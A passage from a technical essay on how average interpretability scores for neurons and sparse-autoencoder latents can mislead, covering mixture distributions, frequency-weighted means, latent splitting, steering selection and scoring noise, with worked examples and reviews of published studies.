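However, the count depends heavily on how the method groups explanations. GPT-4o writes explanations from texts that strongly activate a neuron, another step splits the explanations into single conditions, and a clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar wording. One Llama neuron gets six explanations, including one for the "#" that starts a Python comment and another for the first character of a comment line. A person might well count these two as one meaning. The team also chose the 200 most frequently firing neurons in each layer, which may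 have more meanings than the rest.

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, study an image classifier instead. They take the 50 image patches that activate a neuron most strongly, try to sort them into two to five clusters, and compute an index from three measures of how distinct the clusters are. Neurons in a later layer score higher than neurons in an earlier one.

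One of the three measures has a faulty baseline. The baseline is meant to show how well the patches would separate by chance, but it is made by rotating all the points together, which leaves every distance between them unchanged. The evidence for separate meanings therefore comes from the other two measures, which compare the clusters with image labels and text descriptions. The search range also limits the method to finding at most five meanings.

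### The mean and variance of a mixture

If a share $\pi$ of units belongs to a clear group with mean $\mu_1$ and variance $\sigma_1^2$, and the rest belong to an unclear group with mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$, the whole population has

$$\text{mean} = \pi\mu_1 + (1-\pi)\mu_0$$

$$\text{variance} = \pi\sigma_1^2 + (1-\pi)\sigma_0^2 + \pi(1-\pi)(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2$$

The last term of the variance comes from the distance between the groups. It is largest when the groups are equal in size.

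Suppose two methods are scored by simulation, where 0 is chance. Every unit scores 0.5 under method X, while under method Y half of the units score 0.1 and the other half score 0.9. Both means are 0.5, but X has a variance of zero and Y has a variance of ¼ × 0.8² = 0.16, which is a standard deviation of 0.4.

Reporting the standard deviation next to the mean would distinguish X from Y, but it doesn't generally reveal the shape of a distribution. Two equal groups of scores centred on 0.3 and 0.7, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, have an overall mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.22. A single bell-shaped group can have the same mean and standard deviation.

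Two groups do not always produce two peaks. If the groups are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 0.1 and their centres are only 0.15 apart, the combined distribution has a single peak, and a formal test for two peaks would have no second peak to detect.

### Splitting a difference between two averages

In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way of separating the effect of group shares from the effect of differences within the groups, for comparing rates between populations. Applied to methods A and B, it gives

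$$M_B - M_A = (\pi_B-\pi_A)(\bar\mu_1-\bar\mu_0) + \bar\pi(\mu_{1B}-\mu_{1A}) + (1-\bar\pi)(\mu_{0B}-\mu_{0A})$$

where $M$ is a method's overall mean and a bar marks the average of the values for A and B. The first term is the effect of the shares, and the other two are the effects of changes within the clear and unclear groups.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clear units | 30% | 50% |
| Mean score of clear units | 0.85 | 0.80 |
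| Mean score of unclear units | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Overall mean | 0.64 | 0.66 |

In this invented example, B's overall mean is 0.02 higher because a larger share of its units is clear, even though both of its groups score lower than A's. The difference in shares contributes +0.058, the clear group −0.020 and the unclear group −0.018. Having more units in the clear group may well make B the better method, but a paper that concluded "B's units are slightly easier to understand" would miss both the larger gain from the shares and the loss within each group.

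The reliability of the split depends on the rule for assigning units to groups. Calling every unit above some score clear mixes the two effects. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, the threshold is 0.7, and every score rises by 0.05. The share above the threshold grows from 50% to 62.5%, while the mean of each group rises by only 0.025. The formula then attributes half of the improvement to the shares, although every unit improved by the same amount. Grouping units by something other than the score, such as firing frequency, avoids this problem.

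### Neuron scores: a low pile with a thin tail

In the simulation scores from Bills and colleagues, only about one GPT-2 XL neuron in 300 reached 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht report that neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147 and that a score of 0.718 was better than about 98.5% of neurons. These figures suggest one large group of low scores with a thin tail towards 1, rather than two large groups.

Readers can learn very little about such a tail from the average. In a model with an average score of 0.147, doubling the share of neurons that score above 0.8 from one in 300 to two in 300 would raise the average by only about 0.002.

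Polysemanticity alone probably can't explain scores this low. If half the texts in a test activate the neuron, it would need about 24 equally common meanings for the formula to give a correlation of 0.147, far more than Liu and colleagues count in other models. OpenAI reports that the average rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, so some of the low scores reflect poor explanations. OpenAI also suggests that some neurons may represent a single concept that people don't understand or have words for.

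The value of 0.718 is the average score of directions the team found when looking for better units in the same layer. They started from random directions, each a weighted combination of neurons. For each direction, they repeatedly wrote an explanation and adjusted the direction to fit the predictions from that explanation. The layer therefore contained much more explainable structure than the scores of its individual neurons suggest.

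The human ratings by Bricken and colleagues have a median of 0 for neurons and 12 out of 14 for slices of latents. Neurons and latents are different kinds of unit, so pooling their ratings would give two peaks even if each kind had only one. The rubric also pushes scores apart, because a neuron with four tangled meanings can get the same 0 as one that fires at random. Many of the slices come from the same units, so there are fewer independent observations than slices.

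On the next-word test, latents averaged 74% and neurons 58%, but very different score distributions could produce these averages. Every latent could score 74% and every neuron 58%. Or every unit could be either perfect or at chance, in which case 48% of latents and 16% of neurons would be perfect.

Human raters scored more than half of the latents' slices above 8, the paper's threshold for "quite interpretable". This would be surprising if 52% of latents had worthless explanations, so many latents probably have explanations that are right but incomplete. For neurons, a median of 0 fits better with a majority near chance and a minority well above it.

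In a control experiment, the team shuffled the language model's weights and trained an SAE on the result. Many latents fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file", and were easy to describe. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad categories such as code, and the team couldn't find convincing interpretations for them. So a mixture of interpretable and uninterpretable latents can arise even where there is little to understand, and a high-scoring group doesn't by itself prove that an SAE has found something the model learned.

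### Two peaks in the directions of latents

The clearest two-peaked distributions come from comparing the directions of latents in two SAEs. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two directions align, from 1 (identical) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). The *maximum cosine similarity* of a latent is its highest similarity to any latent in the second SAE. If it is near 1, the second SAE contains a latent with nearly the same direction.

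In early work on a six-layer toy language model, a researcher trained SAEs of six sizes, from 256 to 8,192 latents, on the same 128 neurons. The maximum similarities between latents in the 1,024-latent SAE and those in the largest one had one peak near 1 and another near 0.3. Below 0.5, the histogram was almost identical to one made from random vectors.

A value of 0.3 is the chance level. In 128 dimensions, the similarity between two random directions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{128}$, or about 0.09, and the largest of 8,192 such values is usually nearly four standard deviations above zero, at a little over 0.3. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the largest value would be only about 0.08, so a fixed cut-off can be at chance level in one model and well above it in another.

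As the dictionary grew from 256 to 4,096 latents, the share with high similarity fell from over 90% to under 25%, but the number of such latents rose. If the two groups have similarities of 0.3 and 1, the average falls from about 0.98 to below 0.48 solely because the shares change. Larger dictionaries find more of the reproducible directions along with many others, but someone who saw only the average might conclude that they find worse ones.

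The experiment didn't test whether the latents with high similarity were meaningful. Latents with low similarity might be dead, fit noise in the training data, or represent real concepts that the larger SAE missed.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found two peaks again in a cleaner comparison. They trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 latents, on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched latents one-to-one across the SAEs to maximize average similarity, once using the directions the latents detect and once using the directions they write. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

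By this rule, 42% of latents were shared, compared with 30% in SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B. The pairing also rules out one possible artefact, in which many latents in one SAE match the same latent in the other.

*Aligned Training* gets two peaks from a single SAE. Its *alignment score* for latent $i$ is

$$a_i = e_i \cdot d_i$$

where $e_i$ holds the weights that detect the latent and $d_i$ is the direction it writes. In SAEs for three language models (Pythia 70M, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B), many latents score near 1 and a substantial group scores near 0. The paper conjectures that the group near 0 consists of uninterpretable artefacts of training. In an SAE for a Pythia model, the alignment score had a correlation of 0.65 with maximum cosine similarity but only 0.32 with explanation scores. So the two geometric measures agree fairly well with each other,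 but the evidence that they identify interpretable latents is weaker.

### One broad group in the explanation scores

Paulo and Belrose also scored explanations for the latents in their two smaller SAEs, using detection with 100 active and 100 inactive texts. The average score was 0.72, with a quarter of explanations below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.80. Half of the scores lie in the middle of the range between chance and perfection, where two well-separated groups would leave a gap. There is no sign of such groups in the quartiles, even though the same kind of SAE has two clear peaks in its geometry.

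Quartiles can't rule out overlapping groups of scores. A single bell-shaped group with a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.13 has quartiles near 0.63 and 0.81. Two equal groups centred on 0.64 and 0.80, each with a standard deviation of 0.10, together have almost the same quartiles and also form a single hump.

The correlation of 0.32 from *Aligned Training* makes it plausible that the two groups' explanation scores overlap. In the simplified case where half of the latents lie at each alignment peak, the difference between the halves accounts for about 10% of the variance in explanation scores (0.32 squared). Their average scores are then only about 0.64 standard deviations apart, which is too close for two bell-shaped groups to produce separate peaks. The latents can therefore form two sharp peaks in alignment but only one broad peak in explanation scores.

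Geometric measures show whether training finds a direction repeatedly, or whether a latent detects the same direction that it writes, while explanation scores show whether a judge can use a description to predict when a latent fires. Paulo and Belrose found that latents shared by more SAEs had higher explanation scores on average, but many latents found in only one SAE also scored well. One of these fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865, although the latent's similarity to its partner in the other SAE was 0.10. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its high score, so it shows that such latents exist but not how common they are.

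Even when two scores are both based on text, a latent can score high on one and low on the other. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) measures a latent's sensitivity, which is how reliably it fires on new texts that a language model wrote to activate it. The paper lists eight latents with explanation scores above 0.9 that never fired on these texts, though in three cases the problem may be that the text began immediately with the passage meant to activate the latent. Eight latents drawn at random from those with high sensitivity and explanation scores of 0.6 or less mostly looked interpretable, so their low explanation scores probably reflect bad explanations.

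### Longer explanations

A polysemantic unit can score well if its explanation may list several concepts. An explanation that correctly names $j$ of a neuron's $k$ equally common meanings has an accuracy of $1/2 + j/(2k)$ on an even test. For a neuron with four meanings, the accuracy rises from 0.625 to 0.75, 0.875 and 1 as the list grows from one meaning to four. The correlation is $\sqrt{j/(2k-j)}$, which also reaches 1 with a complete list. Allowing longer lists could therefore remove a lower peak made of polysemantic neurons, even though the neurons themselves haven't changed. Reports should give the number of items with the score, because a score of 1 from a four-item list doesn't mean that the neuron is monosemantic.

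*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that gives each unit five descriptions. PRISM collects texts from the top 1% of the unit's activations and sorts them into five clusters, and a language model describes each cluster. To test a description, the language model writes ten new texts that fit it. The score is the probability that one of these new texts activates the unit more strongly than a random control text does, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

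This test measures whether the described concept activates the unit. It doesn't penalise a description of a polysemantic unit for leaving out other meanings, so a neuron with four meanings can score nearly 1 with a correct description of any one of them.

The explanations from Bills and colleagues, one per neuron, had an average score of 0.64 across 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The comparison also included PRISM's descriptions and randomly chosen descriptions of other neurons.

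| Descriptions | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Part of the rise from 0.64 to 0.85 comes from picking the best of five descriptions, which raises even wrong descriptions from 0.52 to 0.65. PRISM's best description is 0.20 above the matching baseline for wrong descriptions, and the single explanation is about 0.12 above its own. The remaining advantage of 0.08 is about as large as the uncertainty in the individual averages, whose 95% intervals extend 0.06 to 0.09 either side. The average PRISM description scores 0.65, no better than the single explanation.

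On SAE latents, PRISM's best descriptions scored 0.57 for GPT-2 Small and 0.54 for Gemma, against 0.57 and 0.58 for a method that gives one description. If most latents had a single meaning, extra descriptions would add little, which would explain this pattern. But all of these scores are close to chance, so the test may work badly for latents. The test averages activations over texts of up to 512 tokens, which dilutes the signal from a latent that fires on only one or two tokens. The PRISM team concluded that neurons have more reliable interpretations than latents, but this may reflect this averaging, especially since Bricken and colleagues found a large difference in the opposite direction.

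Liu and colleagues also refine the explanation of each meaning separately. In up to five rounds, a language model proposes eight new versions and keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activations. This raised the average correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer they tested, for example from 0.52 to 0.62 in layer 18 of Gemma.

The baseline is the same system without refinement, which already gives each meaning its own explanation. The gains therefore show that refinement helps, but not that splitting a neuron into several meanings does. Their task definition also scores each explanation on the texts for its own meaning. In the simple model above, this removes the penalty for polysemanticity, since every correct explanation would score 1 regardless of $k$. These scores therefore aren't comparable with scores for one explanation of the whole neuron.

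### Splitting the unit itself

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) changes the unit instead of the explanation. The method finds the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron in an image model and works out how much each unit in the previous layer contributed. It groups inputs with similar contributions into clusters and creates a subunit for each cluster. It then divides the neuron's incoming weights among the subunits so that their outputs always add up to the original value. A neuron that responds to dogs, violins and oceans might become three subunits, one for each. The separation isn't always complete, because the subunits share any incoming weight that doesn't clearly belong to one of them.

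Unlike using an SAE, splitting polysemantic neurons into subunits leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but it increases the number of units in the average. For example, if five neurons have one meaning each and score 1, and another five have four meanings each and score 0.625, the average is 0.81. Splitting each polysemantic neuron into four subunits that score 0.70 lowers the average to 0.76, even though every subunit is clearer than the neuron it came from. The average falls because the subunits supply 20 of the 25 scores, whereas the polysemantic neurons supplied five of the ten.

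## Which units are sampled and how much each one counts

In the last example, each subunit counted as much as a whole neuron. Counting every unit equally is also a choice about which population the average describes. One researcher may want to know how clear a random latent from an SAE's dictionary is. Another may care about the latents that fire on a typical token, or about the few that someone would pick for a particular task. The same scores can give a different average for each of these purposes.

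### Uniform and frequency-weighted means

All of these averages are weighted means. If unit $i$ has score $s_i$ and weight $w_i$, the weighted mean is

$$M_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Equal weights give the *uniform mean*, the usual average over a dictionary. Setting each weight to the unit's firing frequency $f_i$ gives the *frequency-weighted mean*, which excludes dead latents because their weight is zero. For a particular task, the weights can be 1 for the chosen latents and 0 for the rest.

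Suppose an SAE has 9,900 latents that score 0.9 and each fire on 0.01% of tokens, and 100 latents that score 0.1 and each fire on 10% of tokens. The uniform mean is

$$\frac{9{,}900 \times 0.9 + 100 \times 0.1}{10{,}000} = 0.892$$

The rare latents have a total weight of 9,900 × 0.0001 = 0.99, and the frequent ones have a total weight of 100 × 0.1 = 10. The frequency-weighted mean is therefore

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.9 + 10 \times 0.1}{10.99} = 0.172$$

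On average, about 11 latents fire on each token, and ten of them are unclear. Someone browsing the dictionary will find almost only clear latents, but most of the latents active in a sentence will be unclear. The second average covers all firings, so tokens that activate many latents count for more. This doesn't happen in a TopK SAE, where every token activates the same number of latents.

The gap between the two means has a simple form:

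$$M_f - M_u = \frac{\text{Cov}(f,s)}{\bar f} = r\,\sigma_s\,\frac{\sigma_f}{\bar f}$$

Here $M_f$ is the frequency-weighted mean, $M_u$ is the uniform mean, $r$ is the correlation between frequency and score, $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of score and frequency, and $\bar f$ is the mean frequency. If frequency and score are uncorrelated, the two means are equal. But firing frequencies vary widely, so $\sigma_f/\bar f$ can be large (about 9 in this example), and even a weak correlation can then make the means differ substantially.

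The frequency-weighted mean is also harder to estimate. A uniform random sample of 100 latents from this dictionary has a 36% chance of containing no frequent latent, and the estimate is then 0.9 instead of the true 0.172. A better method is to draw latents with probability proportional to their frequency and take the plain average of their scores. With 100 draws, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.02.

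### The Google DeepMind experiments

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind criticised the uniform mean in research notes mainly about probing. They argued that removing an unclear latent is usually more useful if the latent fires often, and that the uniform mean ignores this.

They describe an artificial SAE that would exploit the flaw. Suppose the activations have $N$ dimensions and the SAE has $M$ latents. Of these latents, $M-N$ each detect one bigram (a pair of adjacent tokens), and the other $N$ reconstruct everything else. If $M$ is much larger than $N$, nearly every latent is easy to explain, even though the SAE has clarified almost nothing about the model.

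At the sizes used in their experiments, the uniform and frequency-weighted means could differ enormously. Their SAEs have about 131,000 latents, and the activations of the model they studied, Gemma 2 9B, have 3,584 dimensions. If the bigram latents scored 1 and the others 0, the uniform mean would be 0.97. But at most one bigram latent can fire on a token, since each token completes only one pair. If the other latents each fired on half of all tokens, about 1,800 would be active at a time, and the frequency-weighted mean would be below 0.001.

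The team also tried to train frequent latents away. They worked with JumpReLU SAEs, in which a latent fires only if its weighted sum exceeds a threshold learned for that latent. The standard penalty for these SAEs is proportional to the average number of active latents per token:

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. One latent that fires on 10% of tokens costs the same as 1,000 latents that each fire on 0.01%, so training has no particular reason to avoid frequent latents. The modified penalty is

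$$\lambda \sum_i f_i\left(1 + \frac{f_i}{f_0}\right)$$

where the team set $f_0$ to 0.1 or 0.01. With $f_0 = 0.1$, the cost of the frequent latent doubles, while the cost of the 1,000 rare ones rises by only 0.1%.

They compared the result with standard JumpReLU SAEs, TopK SAEs and Gated SAEs, which calculate separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. They scored the latents with a variant of simulation in which the language model estimates only the peak activation in each text. The score is a rank correlation.

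The new penalty removed most of the latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens, without noticeably changing the rest of the frequency histogram. Reconstruction was slightly worse than in standard JumpReLU SAEs with the same number of active latents, but compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. The interpretability results depended on the weighting.

| | Uniform mean | Frequency-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
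| Type of SAE | No clear pattern, with Gated and TopK slightly ahead | Gated best when few latents are active; new penalty tends to beat standard JumpReLU |
| More active latents per token | No clear pattern | Lower scores for nearly all SAEs, but rising scores for the new penalty beyond a certain point |

The authors couldn't explain why scores rose with the new penalty. They also found that latents that fired more often had lower scores at every sparsity level they tested, although the SAEs with the new penalty still had some interpretable latents that fired often.

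*Gemma Scope* (2024), a report on an earlier set of SAEs from the same company, found little difference in interpretability between JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs, whether people rated the latents or a language model simulated them. Smith and colleagues say that in their earlier work they sampled uniformly from latents above a minimum frequency. With that sampling, a difference limited to a small number of frequent latents would barely have changed the average score.

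The frequency-weighted mean is also flawed, because a penalty on frequency changes the weights as well as the latents, so the mean can rise without any latent becoming clearer. If the 100 frequent latents in the example fired on 1% of tokens instead of 10%, with the same scores, the mean would rise from 0.172 to 0.498. One could still call this an improvement, since a typical token would activate one unclear latent instead of ten.

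The weights also depend on the text. When the team fine-tuned SAEs on chat data, latents that fire often in chats counted for more. The team found the scores hard to interpret because they depended so much on the dataset.

### Whether frequent latents mean anything

Penalising frequent latents makes sense if they are useless, but Smith and colleagues weren't sure that they are. They suggested that frequent latents might represent meaningful directions that nobody has yet interpreted, or that some might be legitimate and others not, in which case a penalty on frequency alone would be too crude.

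Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that many frequent latents are meaningful. They call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether dense latents are just a product of training, they took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents (all combinations of their directions) from the model's activations. A new SAE trained on what was left had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by the same number of non-dense latents, the new SAE still learned dense ones. Dense latents therefore reflect something in the model's activations, although this doesn't make each one meaningful.

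Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so the SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. The uniform mean then counts that quantity twice.

The team identified several functions of dense latents. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Others have functions that an ordinary explanation score could easily miss:

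- *Context-binding latents* seem to follow whatever topic is current in a text. One pair switched between casino facts and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. The team amplified such latents and asked a judge which latent of the pair the model's output resembled. With examples from the same text, the judge was unsure in 2% to 5% of cases for the pairs that worked best, but with examples from other texts this rose to between 53% and 80%. An explanation that has to fit every text would probably score badly.
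- *Alphabet latents* raise or lower the probability of next tokens that start with a particular letter. They make up a fifth of the dense latents in layer 25. An explanation based on the texts that activate such a latent may never mention the letter.
- *Nullspace latents* lie largely in directions with little direct effect on which token the model predicts. At least one pair helps regulate how uncertain the prediction is. These latents are hard to interpret from the tokens on which they fire, and they make up 40% of the dense latents in the same layer.

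However, the authors have explained less than half of the dense latents, mostly in a single model, and they suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of rarer features. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports that SAEs with different random seeds find the same subspace of frequent latents but divide it into different latents. So the subspace could be meaningful even if the individual latents are arbitrary, in which case it would be wrong to score latents individually.

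The test could also account for part of the fall in scores at higher firing frequencies. Most explanation scores need texts on which the latent never fires. If a latent fires on each token independently with 10% probability, only 4% of 30-token texts will have no active tokens. Those texts may therefore be unusual in ways unrelated to the latent's meaning.

### Splitting a frequent latent

Smith and colleagues also worried that their penalty might just split a frequent latent into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret. To see how this would affect the averages in the earlier example, suppose each of the 100 frequent latents splits into ten, each firing on a different tenth of the original's tokens.

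| | Uniform mean | Frequency-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 0.892 | 0.172 |
| After, if the new latents score 0.1 | 0.827 | 0.172 |
| After, if the new latents score 0.4 | 0.854 | 0.445 |

If a latent splits into ten that each carry a tenth of its weight and are only as clear as the original, the frequency-weighted mean stays the same. So this kind of split can explain the new SAEs' better frequency-weighted scores only if the new latents score higher than the ones they replaced.

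Splitting a frequent latent could raise scores without improving anyone's understanding of the model. Suppose a latent tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token, and it splits into latents for uncertain tokens in French, in computer code and in legal documents. "French text" is a fairly good description of one of these latents, so its score may be higher than the original's. But the SAE no longer has a latent for uncertainty, which is the quantity the model uses.

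A reader made a similar objection in the discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the research notes that describes the penalty. The reader suggested that frequent latents might together span a dense subspace, and that splitting them could take an SAE further from the model's own features while improving its scores. The team replied that this was plausible and that they had shared the penalty as an idea for others to try, not as a proven improvement. One team member defended makeshift training methods as long as the evaluation measures what researchers care about. The reader answered that these interpretability scores don't reliably measure that.

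Google has since used a version of the penalty more widely. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a large set of SAEs trained on the Gemma 3 models with a secondary penalty on frequent latents. A frequency-weighted comparison between these SAEs and older ones will partly reflect that penalty.

### Matching two groups on frequency

Matching two groups of latents on frequency controls for its effect on scores, but it can also make the comparison uninformative. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* tested whether *stable* latents, which reappear in SAEs with other random seeds, are easier to interpret. Its first design compared the most and least stable latents after matching them on frequency, and found no difference. The matching had put both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no latent was clearly interpretable, so there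 was hardly any difference to find.

A broader sample showed a correlation between stability and interpretability, but partly because latents for single amino acids are both stable and easy to interpret. The team then drew 50 latents from each of three frequency bins that together covered the 20th to 60th percentiles. The 141 latents that passed the density screen each got 24 to 54 intruder trials (median 42). The team counted a latent as interpretable if it scored at least 0.5.

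| Stability | Latents | Interpretable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | 17 | 9 | 53% |
| Below 0.5 | 124 | 8 | 6.5% |

The number of latents that count as interpretable depends heavily on the threshold. Of the 141 latents, 17 reached 0.5, but 61 scored significantly above chance. "Interpretable" also has a narrow meaning here, because a simple rule based only on the highlighted amino acids did slightly better than the language model judge.

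The authors say they chose this frequency band knowing that stability helped there, so the eightfold difference shouldn't be taken as an estimate for the whole dictionary. They also ran a check without a language model judge, using known biological concepts in 21 layers. Within each layer, selecting stable latents raised the share that matched a concept by a factor of 1.72 between the 20th and 60th percentiles of frequency, and by about 1.45 between the 60th and 80th. It made no difference in the top fifth, which would get the most weight in a frequency-weighted average.

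### Choosing latents for steering

Some uses, such as *steering*, need only a few good latents. In steering, a researcher amplifies a latent while the model is writing, to push the text towards a concept. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, SAEs did worse than simple alternatives. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that this was partly due to a poor choice of latents.

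A latent that detects a concept may be useless for producing it. In one study, a latent fires on the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Amplifying a latent for "hair" in a later layer produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

To find useful latents, the authors list the 20 tokens that each latent's direction promotes most. They amplify the latent after the neutral opening "In my experience," and look at whichever of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, they compute

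$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

The latent's *output score* is $P$ with the amplification minus $P$ without it. In random samples of 100 latents per layer from two Gemma models, about 60% of the latents had output scores below 0.01. Dropping these made steering clearly more successful on average, while dropping the same number at random made no significant difference. A latent's *input score* measures how often the tokens that activate it are also among the 20 tokens it promotes. Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score.

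The selection was then tested on AxBench, where scores run from 0 to 2. ReFT-r1 is a competing method that learns from some labelled data.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, new run with all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, new run with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original AxBench result | 0.630 | 0.401 |

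After selection, the SAE is ahead of ReFT-r1 at layer 31 and much closer to it at layer 20. But the paper's claim of a two- to threefold improvement is relative to the original AxBench result. Selection multiplied the score from the authors' own run on all latents by 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, three-quarters of the total increase over the AxBench result was present before any selection. The authors suggest that their run differed from the original because it used different instructions or because the language model judge was unstable.

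The selected latents also cover fewer concepts, because AxBench assigns one latent per layer to each concept and dropping a latent drops its concept. After selection, the SAE's average covers only the remaining concepts, which may be easier for every method, while ReFT-r1's average covers all 500. The higher average is relevant to someone who can choose which concepts to steer towards, but someone who needs a particular concept should count the missing ones as failures.

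*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* provides evidence from 90 SAEs for three models that selecting latents is useful. Choosing latents by output score raised the average steering score from 0.13–0.17 to 0.23–0.29. Without selection, SAEs with a higher mean interpretability score were somewhat better at steering. The rank correlation was 0.30, which means that about 65% of SAE pairs had the same order on both measures.

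The study also proposes selecting latents by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token. The gain from this rule had almost no correlation with mean interpretability (−0.07), so an SAE's mean interpretability is a poor guide to how much it will benefit from selection. This doesn't show that clear latents are bad for steering, because the gain is a percentage of the starting score, and SAEs that start low have more room to improve.

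### Plotting score against frequency

A scatter plot with one point per latent, firing frequency on a logarithmic horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis shows why the two averages differ. In the example at the start of this section, there would be a large cluster of points at 0.01% and 0.9, and a small one at 10% and 0.1. A paper without room for the plot could give a short table instead:

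| Firing frequency | Share of latents | Share of firings | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 9% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 1% | 91% | 0.10 |

Weighting the mean scores by the share of latents gives the uniform mean, and weighting them by the share of firings gives the frequency-weighted mean.

The plot also shows the spread of scores at each frequency. Frequent latents with a mean score of 0.3 might all be mediocre, or they might include a few clear position trackers among many latents near zero. The plot would also show whether a new penalty had made latents clearer, moving points up, or only rarer, moving them left. In the Boltz-1 study, it could have shown the team, before they matched on frequency, that the high-frequency band contained almost no high scores.

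A uniform sample would leave the right-hand side of the plot nearly empty. Drawing the same number of latents from each frequency band avoids this. Researchers can then use the true size of each band to recover both averages.

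## Scoring noise and tests for more than one peak

The height of each point in such a plot is an estimate. A latent that scores 0.7 on 20 texts might score 0.6 or 0.8 on another 20, and in a histogram of scores this error blurs the real differences between units. The blur can merge two groups into one peak. Chance and careless plotting can also produce a second peak where there is only one group.

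### The error in one unit's score

Suppose a judge answers each yes-or-no question about a unit correctly with probability $p$, independently of the other questions. The score from $n$ questions, or trials, has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Take two equally common groups of units, one with a true accuracy of 0.6 and the other with 0.8.

| Trials per unit | Standard error at 0.6 | Standard error at 0.8 | Shape of the histogram |
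|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.09 | One peak at 0.80, with a long slope below it |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.028 | Two separate peaks |

With 200 trials, the curve is only about 2% as high at 0.7 as at 0.6, but with 20 trials it has no dip.

The expected mean is 0.7 with either 20 or 200 trials, but noise widens the distribution of scores. The true accuracies have a variance of 0.01. Using 20 trials adds another 0.01, so half of the variance in the histogram comes from noise, while 200 trials add only 0.001. Noise also makes some units look better than they are. With 20 trials, about 10% of the units score 0.9 or more, although none has a true accuracy above 0.8.

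In an extreme case from the Boltz-1 study, one latent fired somewhere in the supposed intruder in 22 of its 24 intruder trials. On the two clean trials it scored 0.5, exactly the study's threshold for an interpretable latent. Random guessing would get at least one of two such trials right 36% of the time.

The formula does not apply to simulation scores, because they are correlations. Researchers can instead resample the test texts many times and see how much the score varies. The two-peaked similarity scores between SAEs have no trial noise, because they are computed directly from the SAEs' weights.

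### False peaks from few trials or few units

With 20 trials, a unit can get only 21 different scores, in steps of 0.05. If a histogram's bars don't match these steps, some bars cover two possible scores and others only one. Suppose every unit has a true accuracy of 0.7 and the bars are 0.075 wide, each including its lower edge.

| Bar | Possible scores | Share of units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.525–0.600 | 0.55 | 7% |
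| 0.600–0.675 | 0.60, 0.65 | 28% |
| 0.675–0.750 | 0.70 | 19% |
| 0.750–0.825 | 0.75, 0.80 | 31% |
| 0.825–0.900 | 0.85 | 7% |

The histogram has two clear peaks, although the units are identical. Drawing one bar for each possible score removes the false peak. This is harder when the number of trials varies, as it did in the Boltz-1 study. The number was always a multiple of six, so every latent could score exactly 0.5, but many other scores were possible for only some latents. That alone could produce a spike at 0.5 in a fine-grained histogram.

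A small number of units can also produce false peaks. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) discusses a 1914 photograph of 175 students lined up by height, with two peaks. The students were all men, so the peaks can't be explained by the mixing of men and women, as textbooks often explain such a pattern. The article also describes a 1964 experiment with 12 histograms, each of 50 random values from a single normal (bell-shaped) distribution. About eight were irregular enough to look bimodal.

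### Errors that more trials do not remove

A unit's score also depends on which explanation it received, which model judged it and where the texts came from. More trials don't reduce the variation from these sources. Many trials can even give false confidence if they reuse the same texts, because a judge set to always give its most likely answer will repeat its answers almost exactly. The unit's score on new texts might be quite different.

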